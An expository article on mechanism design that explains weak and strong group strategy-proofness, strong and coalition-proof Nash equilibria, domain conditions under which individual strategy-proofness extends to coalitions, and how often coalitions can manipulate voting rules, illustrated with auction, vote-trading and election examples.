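# Mechanism design when participants can act as a group: group strategy-proofness, coalition-proof equilibrium and their limits

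## What does it mean for a mechanism to withstand a coalition?

Mechanism design is the part of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for collective decisions when participants know things the operator does not. A mechanism is a rule that maps participants' reports to an outcome and, where money is used, to payments. An election turns ballots into a winner, and an auction turns bids into a sale and a price. The operator would like to act on what the participants really want, but sees only their reports, which may be false.

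Much of the theory concerns direct mechanisms, in which each participant reports her preferences. The domain is the set of preferences she may have. Her true preferences are private, so nobody can check the report, and designers usually choose a rule that gives her no reason to lie. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no single participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Strategy-proofness guarantees that no participant can gain by lying alone, but bidders can talk to each other before an auction, and voters can organise. A coalition is any set of participants who choose their reports or actions jointly. Even when honesty is best for each member acting alone, the coalition may still gain by lying together. Whether it can depends on what counts as a gain and on how members can help or harm one another.

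### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 3, they submit sealed bids, and a fixed order of priority settles ties. If all three bid honestly, the 10-bidder wins, pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. The other two get nothing and pay nothing.

A bidder acting alone cannot do better than bidding her true value, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. The proof in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) compares her value with the highest rival bid. If the rival bid is lower, a truthful bid wins the item at a profit, and any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and earns nothing. If the rival bid is higher, a truthful bid loses and she pays nothing, and any other bid either also loses or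 wins at a loss.

Honest bidding may not be a bidder's best strategy if the bids aren't sealed. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022), which credits the auction to a 1961 paper by William Vickrey, considers a version in which bidders announce their bids in turn. Suppose the first bidder has a value of 10, and the others plan to bid 9 if she bids 10 and 0 otherwise. She then earns 1 by bidding honestly and 10 by bidding 11.

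### Weak and strong group strategy-proofness

In the group versions, t is the list of everyone's true preferences, and t′ is a list that differs from t only in the entries of a coalition C. The mechanism f selects the outcome f(t) if participants report t and f(t′) if they report t′. Participant i's payoff under her true preferences is uᵢ.

- A mechanism is **strategy-proof** if uᵢ(f(t)) ≥ uᵢ(f(t′)) for every t and every t′ that differs from t only in i's own entry.
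- It is **weakly group strategy-proof** if there are no t, C and t′ for which uᵢ(f(t′)) > uᵢ(f(t)) for every member i of C.
- It is **strongly group strategy-proof** if there are no t, C and t′ for which uᵢ(f(t′)) ≥ uᵢ(f(t)) for every member i of C, with a strict inequality for at least one of them.

Weak group strategy-proofness rules out joint lies that benefit every member of the coalition, while the strong version also rules out those that benefit at least one member and harm none. A coalition may have a single member, so both versions imply strategy-proofness.

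Many papers use "group strategy-proof" without adding "weakly" or "strongly", so readers have to check which version is meant. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) defines both. The unqualified term refers to the weak version in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023), on matching, and to the strong version in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026), on house allocation. The word "weak" can also appear in a definition of the strong version. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) describes a strongly group strategy-proof rule as one that is immune to "weak manipulation", because excluding even weak manipulations gives stronger protection.

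The auction passes the weak test. When everyone bids honestly, nobody has a payoff below zero, so every member of a successful coalition would have to end with a positive profit. There is only one item and losers get zero, so a coalition of two or more always contains somebody who does not strictly gain. A single bidder cannot gain by lying either, because the auction is strategy-proof.

The second-price auction fails the strong test. If the 8-bidder bids 0, she is no worse off, since she would have lost anyway, but the winner pays 3 instead of 8. The loser can lower the winner's payment this way because the auction is bossy, meaning that a participant can change another's assignment without changing her own. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) lists the second-price auction among several bossy rules in practical use.

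A side payment, meaning money that coalition members pay one another outside the mechanism, gives the 8-bidder a reason to cooperate. Any payment between 0 and 5 leaves both bidders better off than honest bidding did. If the winner pays 2, for example, she keeps a profit of 5 and the 8-bidder gets 2 instead of nothing.

A coin toss can partly replace payments between bidders. Suppose the two high bidders toss a coin before the auction. On heads, the 8-bidder stays out and the 10-bidder wins at a price of 3. On tails, the 10-bidder stays out and the 8-bidder wins at 3. Both gain on average, so the weak guarantee holds against coalitions that choose definite reports, as in the definitions above, but not against coalitions that randomise jointly and whose members care about their average payoffs.

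| What the 10-bidder and 8-bidder do | Price | Payoff of 10-bidder | Payoff of 8-bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8-bidder drops out | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 8-bidder drops out for a payment of 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| A coin decides who drops out | 3 | 3.5 on average | 2.5 on average |

### Strong Nash equilibrium

When a mechanism does not make honesty optimal, or a situation does not involve reports, the theory uses equilibria of games. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and it is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs.

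Aumann (1959), in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, extended the idea to groups. As he restated it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), a profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members by jointly changing their strategies while the other players play as before. Aumann had long sequences of plays in mind, and used the concept to make precise the idea of a steady state that players would not tend to leave.

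With definite reports, a mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof exactly when honest reporting is a strong Nash equilibrium for every list of true preferences in the domain. Strong group strategy-proofness also has an equilibrium counterpart, which Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, call super strong Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. Honest bids of 10, 8 and 3 are a strong Nash equilibrium in Aumann's sense but not a super strong one.

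Strong Nash equilibrium is so demanding that some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have none. In the version in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996), each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Defection is better for each player whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not strong, because both players would gain by jointly switching to cooperation.

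This verdict seems odd because the joint move away from mutual defection would not last. Each player would want to defect as soon as she expected the other to cooperate. If the two cannot make a binding agreement, a promise that both would break seems a poor reason to reject the equilibrium.

### Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) builds a concept around this objection. Players can discuss strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, and so does any agreement to depart from it. The definition is therefore recursive, since what counts as stable for a large group depends on what counts as stable for smaller ones. *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1999) gives the definition as follows.

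1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives her the highest payoff available.
2. Now take a game with n players, and suppose that the definition is already in place for all games with fewer. Pick a profile and a coalition smaller than the whole group. Hold the outsiders' strategies fixed, which leaves a smaller game among the members. The profile is self-enforcing if, for every such coalition, the members' part of it is coalition-proof in their smaller game.
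3. A profile is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile gives every player strictly more.

With two players, the only smaller coalitions are individuals, so "self-enforcing" means "Nash equilibrium", and a coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium such that no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, so mutual defection is coalition-proof.

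Moreno and Wooders give an equivalent formulation that is easier to use with larger groups. A coalition's deviation counts only if no smaller group inside the coalition has a further deviation that is itself self-enforcing and benefits everyone in that smaller group. Someone who abandons a deviating coalition may therefore take fellow members with her but may not recruit outsiders. It is easy to imagine settings where this restriction would not hold.

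Peleg and Sudhölter construct an example that shows the difference from group strategy-proofness. Three voters decide on three projects, each by majority vote. Each voter gains 4 from her own favourite project, and loses 1 from one of the others and 2 from the third. If they vote honestly, each project gets one vote and fails, so everybody gets 0. If they all vote yes on everything, every project passes and everybody gets 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. All three gain from lying, so the rule is not even weakly group strategy-proof.

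Honest voting is nevertheless coalition-proof, because two of the voters have reason to break the deal. Both lose 2 from the same project. Once the log-roll is in place, they can both switch to no on that project, defeat it, and raise their own payoffs from 1 to 3. Neither can then gain by changing her vote again. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that honesty is coalition-proof for a class of voting rules that includes this one. They also note that strategy-proofness does not guarantee this property, citing Peleg's earlier result that pivotal mechanisms are not coalition-proof. Those mechanisms charge participants whose reports change the decision, and they make honesty optimal for each participant alone.

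### When no such equilibrium exists

Every strong Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but the converses are false. A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibria may not exist.

Strong equilibria are the rarer of the two. Braggion and colleagues prove that games with a strong equilibrium in which at least one player randomises have measure zero, so a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of having one. In practice, this leaves strong equilibria in which nobody randomises, and the prisoner's dilemma has none. Deciding whether a given game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For two-player games, however, Braggion and colleagues give an algorithm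 that runs in polynomial expected time after small random perturbations of the payoffs.

Coalition-proof equilibria always exist in finite two-player games, since there is always a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players. With three players, they may not exist. Moreno and Wooders describe a version of matching pennies in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Players 1 and 2 can then switch to tails together and get their highest possible payoff, so neither has a reason to abandon the plan. The mirror-image equilibrium fails for the same reason. In the only other Nash equilibrium, everybody tosses a fair coin, and players 1 and 2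 expect to lose half a penny each. If they both choose heads instead, they break even on average, and neither can do better by deviating alone. The game therefore has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

Players 1 and 2 want to coordinate with each other while staying unpredictable to player 3, but they cannot do both by tossing independent coins. Moreno and Wooders let players agree to randomise jointly. Players 1 and 2 then follow a single coin, player 3 tosses her own, and this agreement is stable. However, joint randomisation does not always make a stable agreement possible. In another three-player game that Moreno and Wooders analyse, the player with the lowest payoff under any proposed agreement can find a partner for a profitable and self-enforcing deviation.

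They also give a sufficient condition for existence. We repeatedly delete every action that is strictly worse for its player than some alternative, whatever the others do, until no such action remains. If one of the surviving action profiles is at least as good for every player as each of the others, it is coalition-proof. This holds automatically when only one profile survives, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

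### Four assumptions behind the definitions

There is a good case for the weak test when coalition members cannot pay each other. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* defends it on the ground that when every member strictly gains, each clearly has an incentive to take part. When members can pay each other, only the coalition's total gain matters, and even the strong test is too lenient. It ignores a joint lie that leaves one member worse off by 1 and another better off by 5, though a transfer of 2 from the second to the first would leave both better off. Bribe-proofness is meant to address this by requiring that no participant can gain by paying another to misreport.

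Members of a coalition may need to know each other's preferences. The 10-bidder, for example, has to find the right person to pay, because the price stays at 8 if the 3-bidder drops out instead. Both forms of group strategy-proofness rule out a profitable lie at every possible list of preferences, so they protect even against a fully informed coalition. That is probably more protection than many real coalitions call for. When members hold private information, "gain" has to be redefined. Moreno and Wooders count a deviation as an improvement if no member expects to lose, whatever her private information, and each member expects to gain given at least one piece of information she might hold. They also let members combine a false report by one with disobedience by another. In a variant of matching pennies, player 1 privately learns heads or tails and reports it to a mediator, who tells the others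 what to play. Neither a lie by player 1 nor disobedience by player 2 achieves anything alone, but together they turn a loss of a penny each into a gain of a penny each.

The right standard depends on whether the coalition's agreement binds. If members can sign enforceable contracts, strong Nash equilibrium is the natural standard, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma does not meet it. If they can only talk, coalition-proofness fits better. An agreement can also be partly self-enforcing. In the auction, the 8-bidder has no reason to break her promise to drop out, since she cannot profitably outbid an honest rival who values the item at 10. But the winner has a reason to withhold the 2 she promised, unless she paid in advance or expects to meet the 8-bidder again. The coin toss needs no contract if the 8-bidder bids 11 on tails, because a 10-bidder who broke her word would then have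 to pay 11 to win.

All the definitions so far allow coalitions of any size. A k-strong equilibrium, which Braggion and colleagues also study, has to resist only coalitions of at most k players, on the reasoning that large groups often cannot organise. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) uses the corresponding notion for mechanisms, weak pairwise strategy-proofness, which limits coalitions to two. Whether a mechanism passes can depend on this limit. Suppose the values in the auction change from 10, 8 and 3 to 10, 8 and 8. If one of the 8-bidders drops out, the other still holds the price at 8, so no pair can help one of its members without hurting the other, and no pair has a saving to share. A coalition can gain only if it includes all three bidders and both losers cut their bids together to lower the price.

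## When does protection against one liar already protect against groups?

We can break any joint lie into steps in which the members switch from their true reports to their false ones, one at a time. If the mechanism is strategy-proof, no member benefits from her own switch, because honesty is best for her whatever the others report. A coalition can therefore gain only if its members' lies help each other. Some domains and mechanisms prevent this, so protection against one liar extends to groups.

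### Two failures: a public project and a vote trade

Suppose three people decide whether to build a public project. Two would gain 10 each and the third would lose 30. The pivotal mechanism, from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves family, builds the project if the reported values add up to more than zero. A person is pivotal if the decision would have been different without her report. She then pays the others' net loss from the change, calculated from their reports.

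Honest reports add up to −10, so the project does not go ahead, and the opponent pays 20 for blocking it. If both supporters report 40, the total is 50 and the project goes ahead. Neither supporter is pivotal, because the other's 40 alone outweighs the opponent's −30. Neither therefore pays, and each gains 10.

| Reports of the two supporters | Project | Payoffs of the supporters | Payoff of the opponent |
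|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | No | 0 and 0 | −20 |
| 40 and 10 | Yes | −10 and 10 | −30 |
| 40 and 40 | Yes | 10 and 10 | −30 |

A supporter who lies alone has to pay 20 for a project worth 10 to her. Her lie helps the other supporter, and if the other supporter lies too, she no longer has to pay. The deal needs no enforcement, because a supporter whose partner reports 40 already gets the project for free and can't gain by backing out. In *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007) trace the problem to Green and Laffont (1979), who assumed that coalition members could pay each other, though the two supporters here don't need side payments.

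Voters can trade favours too. Preferences are separable if a voter's opinion on each issue does not depend on what happens on the others. Suppose three voters with separable preferences decide issues A and B by separate majority votes. Voter 1 gains 3 if A passes and loses 1 if B passes, voter 2 gains 3 from B and loses 1 from A, and voter 3 opposes both. If they vote honestly, each issue gets one yes vote and fails. If voters 1 and 2 both vote yes on both issues, both pass. Each of the two loses 1 from her own lie and gains 3 from the other's, for a net gain of 2.

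A different quota would not prevent vote trading. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, cite a 1991 theorem about clubs that elect any number of candidates. With separable preferences, the only strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike and can produce every outcome are quota rules, which elect everyone with at least q votes. All of them allow trades if there are at least two voters and two candidates. If q is 2 or more, two voters can each add a vote for the other's candidate when both candidates are one vote short. If q is 1, each can stop voting for a candidate the other opposes. In an example in Barberà (2008), *Group strategy-proof social choice functions*, two voters each elect a favourite candidate, though both would rather have nobody than have both, so they do better if they both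 vote for nobody.

### Why no coalition can exploit the median

Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, like tax rates or locations along a road. A preference is single-peaked if it has one favourite point, the peak, and falls with movement away from it in either direction. Everyone reports a peak, and the rule selects the median.

With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, the median outcome is 5. To raise it, the 2-voter or the 5-voter has to report more than 5, but both prefer 5 to anything higher. The 9-voter would like a higher outcome, but her report is already above the median, so exaggerating has no effect. By the same reasoning, only the 5-voter and the 9-voter can lower the outcome, and both would be worse off.

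The median rule is strongly group strategy-proof for any odd number of voters n, because any coalition that changes the outcome hurts at least one of its members. Let m be the median of the voters' true peaks, and suppose a coalition moves the outcome up to m′. At least (n + 1)/2 of the true peaks are at or below m, but fewer than (n + 1)/2 of the new reports are. So at least one coalition member has a peak at or below m and reported something above it. Moving from m to m′ takes the outcome further from her peak on the same side, so she is strictly worse off. The same argument, with directions reversed, applies when a coalition moves the outcome down.

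The mean lacks this protection because the 9-voter can pull it up alone by exaggerating. But many other rules share the median's protection. Moulin proved in 1980 that the anonymous strategy-proof rules that can select every point on the line are exactly those that take the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed points. For example, if all the fixed points are at the bottom of the line, the rule selects the lowest peak. The counting argument applies to all these rules because a coalition cannot move the fixed points.

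Protection against one liar may not protect against groups when the decision has more than one dimension. Majority voting on two issues takes the median on each, and we have seen that voters can trade votes across the issues. A similar problem arises when a rule has to select an interval, which has two endpoints, rather than a point. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) finds that with an odd number of people, the median rule is the only one that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. It also finds that with two or more people, no rule is efficient, anonymous and group strategy-proof.

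### Rich domains

Le Breton and Zaporozhets look for a property of the domain that makes every strategy-proof rule weakly group strategy-proof. They consider public decisions, in which everybody gets the same outcome, and assume that everyone has the same set of admissible preferences. For simplicity, we also assume that every alternative is the unique favourite under some admissible preference.

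The domain is rich if, for any admissible preference that ranks y above x, there is another admissible preference that satisfies two conditions. It has y as its unique favourite, and it ranks x strictly above every other alternative that the first preference ranked below x or tied with x.

To see why this is enough, suppose a coalition's lie changes the outcome from x to y, and every member prefers y. Now suppose every member reports the altered preference instead. We can work out the result in two ways.

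Start from the honest reports, which give x, and switch one member to her altered preference. Suppose the outcome changed to some z. By strategy-proofness, she must originally like x at least as much as z, so her altered preference ranks x strictly above z. But then someone who really had the altered preference could gain by reporting the original one. The outcome therefore stays at x, and it is still x after all the members have switched. (This step uses a relative of Maskin monotonicity, a central condition in implementation theory.)

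If the members instead start from their lies, the outcome is y, and they can again switch to the altered preference one at a time. Each member ranks y first under that preference and could get it by keeping her lie, so the outcome must stay y. The same reports would then have to give both x and y, so no such coalition exists.

The full set of single-peaked preferences is rich. If x and y are on opposite sides of the old peak, for example, the new preference can peak at y, decline slowly towards x and drop steeply on the other side. Separable preferences lack this flexibility. In the vote trade, voter 1 prefers passing both issues to passing neither, and passing neither to passing B alone. If passing both became her favourite, she would have to want B whether or not the other issue passes, so she would now prefer passing B alone to passing neither.

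Le Breton and Zaporozhets show that single-peaked preferences on a tree (a network without loops) are also rich. Vannucci (2019), in *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules*, proves an equivalence that covers location problems on a large class of networks, including trees.

A rich domain may still have no attractive strategy-proof rules. The set of all preferences is rich, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategy-proof rule on it with at least three possible outcomes must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship withstands coalitions in the weak sense because the dictator has nothing to gain from joining one.

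### Sequential inclusion

Richness requires a domain to contain many preferences, so a domain can lose it by shrinking. Suppose people choosing a point on a line care only about its distance from their peaks. These preferences are single-peaked, but they cannot fall slowly on one side and steeply on the other, so the domain is not rich. Barberà, Berga and Moreno's condition in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010) avoids this problem because it applies to each profile of preferences separately. If a domain satisfies the condition, so does every smaller domain inside it.

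If two people, i and j, both strictly prefer alternative y to alternative z, we can call i safe for j when j strictly prefers y to everything that i ranks at or below z. In symbols, L(Rᵢ, z) ⊆ L̄(Rⱼ, y), where L(Rᵢ, z) contains everything that i ranks at or below z and L̄(Rⱼ, y) everything that j ranks strictly below y. A preference profile satisfies sequential inclusion if, for every y and z, at least one of any two people who strictly prefer y to z is safe for the other and these comparisons never form a cycle.

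If every profile satisfies this condition, every strategy-proof rule is weakly group strategy-proof. Suppose a group's joint lie would change the outcome from z to y, which every member prefers. Since there are no cycles, some member is safe for all the others. Let her lie first. By strategy-proofness, she likes the new outcome no better than z, so all the others still prefer y to it. Applying the condition to y and this new outcome determines which remaining member lies next, and so on. When only one member is left, she still prefers y to the current outcome and can bring about y by lying, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

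In the vote trade there is no safe person to start with. Voter 1 ranks passing B alone below passing neither issue, but it is voter 2's favourite outcome, and the roles are reversed for passing A alone. With single-peaked preferences there is always a safe person. If y is to the left of z, everyone who prefers y to z ranks z above all points to its right and all points sufficiently far to its left. Only the cutoff on the left differs between people, so the sets L(Rᵢ, z) are nested, and the person with the smallest set is safe for everyone else.

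Single-dipped preferences, which have a worst point instead of a best one, also satisfy the condition. Domains that mix the two types, as when some people want to live near a new facility and others far from it, need a weaker version of the condition and enough admissible preferences. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) describes all the strategy-proof rules when everyone knows who has which type. Under these rules, the single-peaked people first report their favourite among the possible outcomes, and their answers narrow the choice to at most two alternatives.

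The weaker version lets us replace the preferences of the people who prefer y to z before checking sequential inclusion. The new preferences must still rank y above z, and must rank z strictly above every alternative that it was previously ranked above or tied with. The set of all preferences satisfies this version, but violates sequential inclusion itself when there are four or more alternatives. So sequential inclusion is not necessary for the equivalence on a given domain. But Barberà reports a partial converse, that sequential inclusion must hold if strategy-proof rules are group strategy-proof on a domain and on every smaller domain inside it.

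| Domain | Rich? | Sequential inclusion? | Are all strategy-proof rules weakly group strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single-peaked preferences on a line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences based on distance from a peak on a line | No | Yes | Yes |
| All preferences over four or more alternatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separable preferences over two or more issues | No | No | No |

### Rules with at most three outcomes

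Sequential inclusion always holds when there are at most three alternatives. Suppose the members of a coalition all want to replace the outcome z with y, and the only other alternative is w. Let the members who prefer w to z lie first. They prefer both other alternatives to z, so by strategy-proofness none of them can change the outcome. The remaining members rank w no higher than z, so y is their favorite. Their lies may change the outcome to w, but never to y, because strategy-proofness prevents any member from getting an outcome she prefers by lying.

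*On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (Rao, Basile and Rao, 2021) shows that only the number of outcomes the rule can select matters. There may be more alternatives than selectable outcomes, and people may be indifferent between alternatives, provided that the number of voters is finite. The proof uses preference reversal. A rule has this property if, whenever the outcome changes from x to y, at least one person whose report changed ranked x at least as high as y in her old report and y at least as high as x in her new one. *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness* (Berga and Moreno, 2020) shows that preference reversal implies group strategy-proofness when preferences are strict. If a coalition's lie changes the outcome from x to y, only its members have changed their reports, so at least one of them must have preferred x and would lose from the lie.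 The converse holds with up to three alternatives but not with four.

The equivalence is also guaranteed only up to three outcomes, since the vote trade breaks it with four: A, B, both or neither. Barberà states that if a rule uses only the rankings of its k possible outcomes, and no coalition of up to k − 2 people can manipulate it, then no coalition can. With four outcomes, checking individuals and pairs is therefore enough.

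Lotteries count as separate outcomes. Le Breton and Zaporozhets point out that random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and selects her favourite, is strategy-proof but not group strategy-proof. Suppose each of two voters values her own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a shared second choice at 0.8. If both report truthfully, each gets 0.5 on average. If both name the second choice, each gets 0.8 for certain. There are only three alternatives, but the rule can produce six lotteries, including the three that pick one alternative for certain.

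### Private goods and nonbossiness

In a public decision, nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself, but with private goods this may be possible. Suppose a manager asks two employees to name their favourite day off, then gives each the day the other named. Neither can affect her own day, so the rule is strategy-proof. Ann wants Monday and Beth wants Friday. If they answer honestly, Ann gets Friday and Beth gets Monday. If Ann says Friday and Beth says Monday, both get the day they want, so the rule fails even the weak test.

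Nonbossiness rules out this kind of favour. Suppose people care only about their own assignments and are never indifferent between two different ones. Suppose also that the domain allows a person to move any assignment to the top of her ranking and leave the rest in order. Then any rule that is both strategy-proof and nonbossy is strongly group strategy-proof.

The proof resembles the one for rich domains. Suppose a coalition's lie changes the allocation from a to a′, making no member worse off and at least one better off. Let each member i report an altered ranking that moves a′ᵢ, her assignment after the lie, to the top.

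1. Start from the honest reports and switch one member to her altered ranking. If a′ᵢ is what she already had, she keeps it, because it is now her favourite. If a′ᵢ is better than what she had, she cannot get it this way, since she would then have gained by lying. The two rankings agree about everything else, so by strategy-proofness her assignment stays the same. By nonbossiness, so does everyone else's. After all the members have switched, the allocation is still a.
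2. Start from the lie and switch one member. She could get a′ᵢ by sticking to her lie, and it is now her favourite, so she still gets it. By nonbossiness, nobody else's assignment changes. After all the members have switched, the allocation is still a′.

The same reports cannot produce two different allocations, so the coalition cannot exist.

With strict preferences, the converse is also true. A bossy participant can change another person's assignment without changing her own, and the other person must prefer one of the two assignments. When truthful reports would produce the worse one, the bossy participant can misreport to produce the better one. This helps one member of the pair without hurting the other, which violates the strong test. Top trading cycles, a method for exchanging houses, is the best-known rule that meets both conditions.

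### A common structure for private goods

The weak test does not require nonbossiness. The second-price auction, for example, is bossy, but no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by misreporting. *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies* (2016), also by Barberà, Berga and Moreno, examines why so many strategy-proof rules for private goods are also group strategy-proof. It covers rules for matching, division, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions. These include the Gale-Shapley mechanism for matching and the uniform rule for dividing a fixed amount of a good among people who each have an ideal share.

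The explanation combines a richness condition on the domain with two properties of the rule, respectfulness and joint monotonicity. Respectfulness is a limited form of nonbossiness. Roughly, if someone reports a greater liking for what she already gets and ends up equally well off, everyone else should end up equally well off too. Joint monotonicity requires that when several people simultaneously report a greater liking for what they already get, none of them ends up worse off.

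These properties play the same roles as the two steps of the nonbossiness proof. Suppose every member strictly gained from a joint lie. If the members start from honest reports and switch to altered preferences one at a time, respectfulness keeps everyone's welfare unchanged, so they end up without the gains. If they start from the lie and switch to those altered preferences together, joint monotonicity ensures that they keep what the lie gave them. The same reports would then have to leave the members both with and without their gains, which is impossible.

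These conditions are not the only sufficient ones. *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies: Revisited* gives a different set, based on a new interpretation of bossiness. That set covers all the rules in the 2016 paper and a further family of priority rules.

In two-sided matching, stability can take the place of such conditions. A matching is stable if nobody prefers being alone to being with her partner and no two people prefer each other to their current partners. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* shows that a stable rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is group strategy-proof, provided that people on at least one side of the market may rank any two partners first and second. If this is true of both sides, however, no stable rule is strategy-proof, so the equivalence is vacuous. *Strategy-proof and group strategy-proof stable mechanisms*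 (2020) proves the equivalence for stable mechanisms that allocate resources by priority to people who may want several units.

### What indifference changes

In a public decision with strict preferences, the weak and strong tests are the same, because any change of outcome makes each person either better or worse off. The tests can differ when someone is indifferent. Suppose three people vote between a and b, with ties going to b. One prefers a, one prefers b and the third is indifferent and abstains. If everyone votes honestly, b wins. If the indifferent voter instead votes for a, then a wins, so the first voter gains and the indifferent voter loses nothing. Majority rule therefore fails the strong test, but it passes the weak one, as every strategy-proof rule with two outcomes does.

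The median rule has a similar problem if people can have a range of equally good favourites instead of a single peak. Suppose the 5-voter is equally happy with anything from 5 to 7, and the rule uses the lower end of her range. She can report 7 to help the 9-voter without making herself worse off. The weak guarantee still holds, because anyone who has to raise her report to move the median up cannot gain from the move.

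For private goods, the nonbossiness lemma can fail when participants are indifferent between outcomes. Suppose Ann chooses between two houses and Beth gets the other, and the rule gives Ann the larger one if she is indifferent. This rule is strategy-proof, and it is nonbossy because Beth's house changes only when Ann's does. But if Ann is indifferent and Beth wants the larger house, Ann can claim to prefer the smaller one, which helps Beth and leaves Ann no worse off. The first step of the proof fails here because altering Ann's ranking can move her to a different house that she likes just as much, and nonbossiness does not restrict what happens to the others when her own assignment changes.

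## How easily can a group of voters change an election?

Voters cannot manipulate the median rule when their preferences are single-peaked, but in most elections they may rank the candidates in any order. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if at least three candidates can win such an election, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, which coalitions cannot manipulate either.

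The theorem shows that under every other rule, somebody can gain by lying in at least one possible electorate, but that electorate might be very unusual. To compare real voting rules, we need to know how often a coalition could succeed and how many voters it would need.

### One electorate under four rules

Suppose 100 voters choose between candidates A, B and C. Forty-five voters favour A, 35 favour B and 20 favour C. B is the compromise candidate, so everyone who favours A or C ranks B second. Of B's supporters, 18 rank A second and 17 rank C second.

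Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most first choices wins, so A wins by 10 votes. B's supporters already vote for her, but C's supporters can help her by switching. Ten switches produce a tie at 45 votes, so the smallest successful coalition has 11 members, or 10 if ties go to B. No coalition can elect C, because only 37 voters prefer C to A, fewer than the 45 who vote for A.

The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with 135 points to A's 108 and C's 57. This time A's supporters have a reason to lie. If they "bury" B by ranking her last, she loses one point per ballot, and 28 such ballots are enough to elect A.

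The maximin rule elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. B's worst result is 55 votes, against A, while A's worst is 45, against B. If 36 of A's supporters rank B below C, B gets only 44 votes against C, and A wins.

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of her ballots to the next choice listed. C is removed first, her 20 votes go to B, and B beats A by 55 to 45. With three candidates, this is the same as a runoff between the top two. A's supporters cannot win a runoff against B, so they would have to get B removed in the first round. A and C would then need at least 35 votes each, but they have only 65 supporters between them.

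| Rule | Honest winner | Smallest successful coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 11 supporters of C, who elect B |
| Borda | B | 28 supporters of A, who elect A |
| Maximin | B | 36 supporters of A, who elect A |
| Runoff or IRV | B | None |

These preferences are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, so the median rule would also elect B, and no coalition could gain by voting dishonestly. Coalitions can manipulate the Borda and maximin rules because these rules let voters rank B last, which no voter with single-peaked preferences on this line would do honestly.

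### Random electorates

Researchers usually start with one of two random models to study how often coalitions can succeed. Under impartial culture, each voter independently draws a ranking of the candidates, and all rankings are equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely. With 100 voters and two candidates, impartial culture nearly always produces a nearly even split, while impartial anonymous culture makes a 100–0 result as likely as a 50–50 one.

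Dominique Lepelley and Boniface Mbih were measuring the frequency of manipulable elections by 1987. Under impartial anonymous culture, this frequency can be calculated geometrically. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and a coalition can succeed when the shares of voters who hold each ranking satisfy certain linear inequalities. These inequalities define a region in the space of all possible shares, and the region's volume gives the limiting frequency in large electorates. In *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, Wilson and Pritchard (2012) used software that computes such volumes to confirm the known value for plurality, 7/24, and to find the exact value for Borda, 132,953/264,600. They also report an earlier result of 14/27 for antiplurality, under which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins.

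| Rule, with three candidates | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 29.2% |
| Borda | 100% | 50.2% |
| Antiplurality | 50% | 51.9% |

The figure for plurality is 100% because, in a large electorate under impartial culture, the winner has about a third of the first choices, but about half the voters prefer the runner-up to the winner. If those voters all vote for the runner-up, she wins easily.

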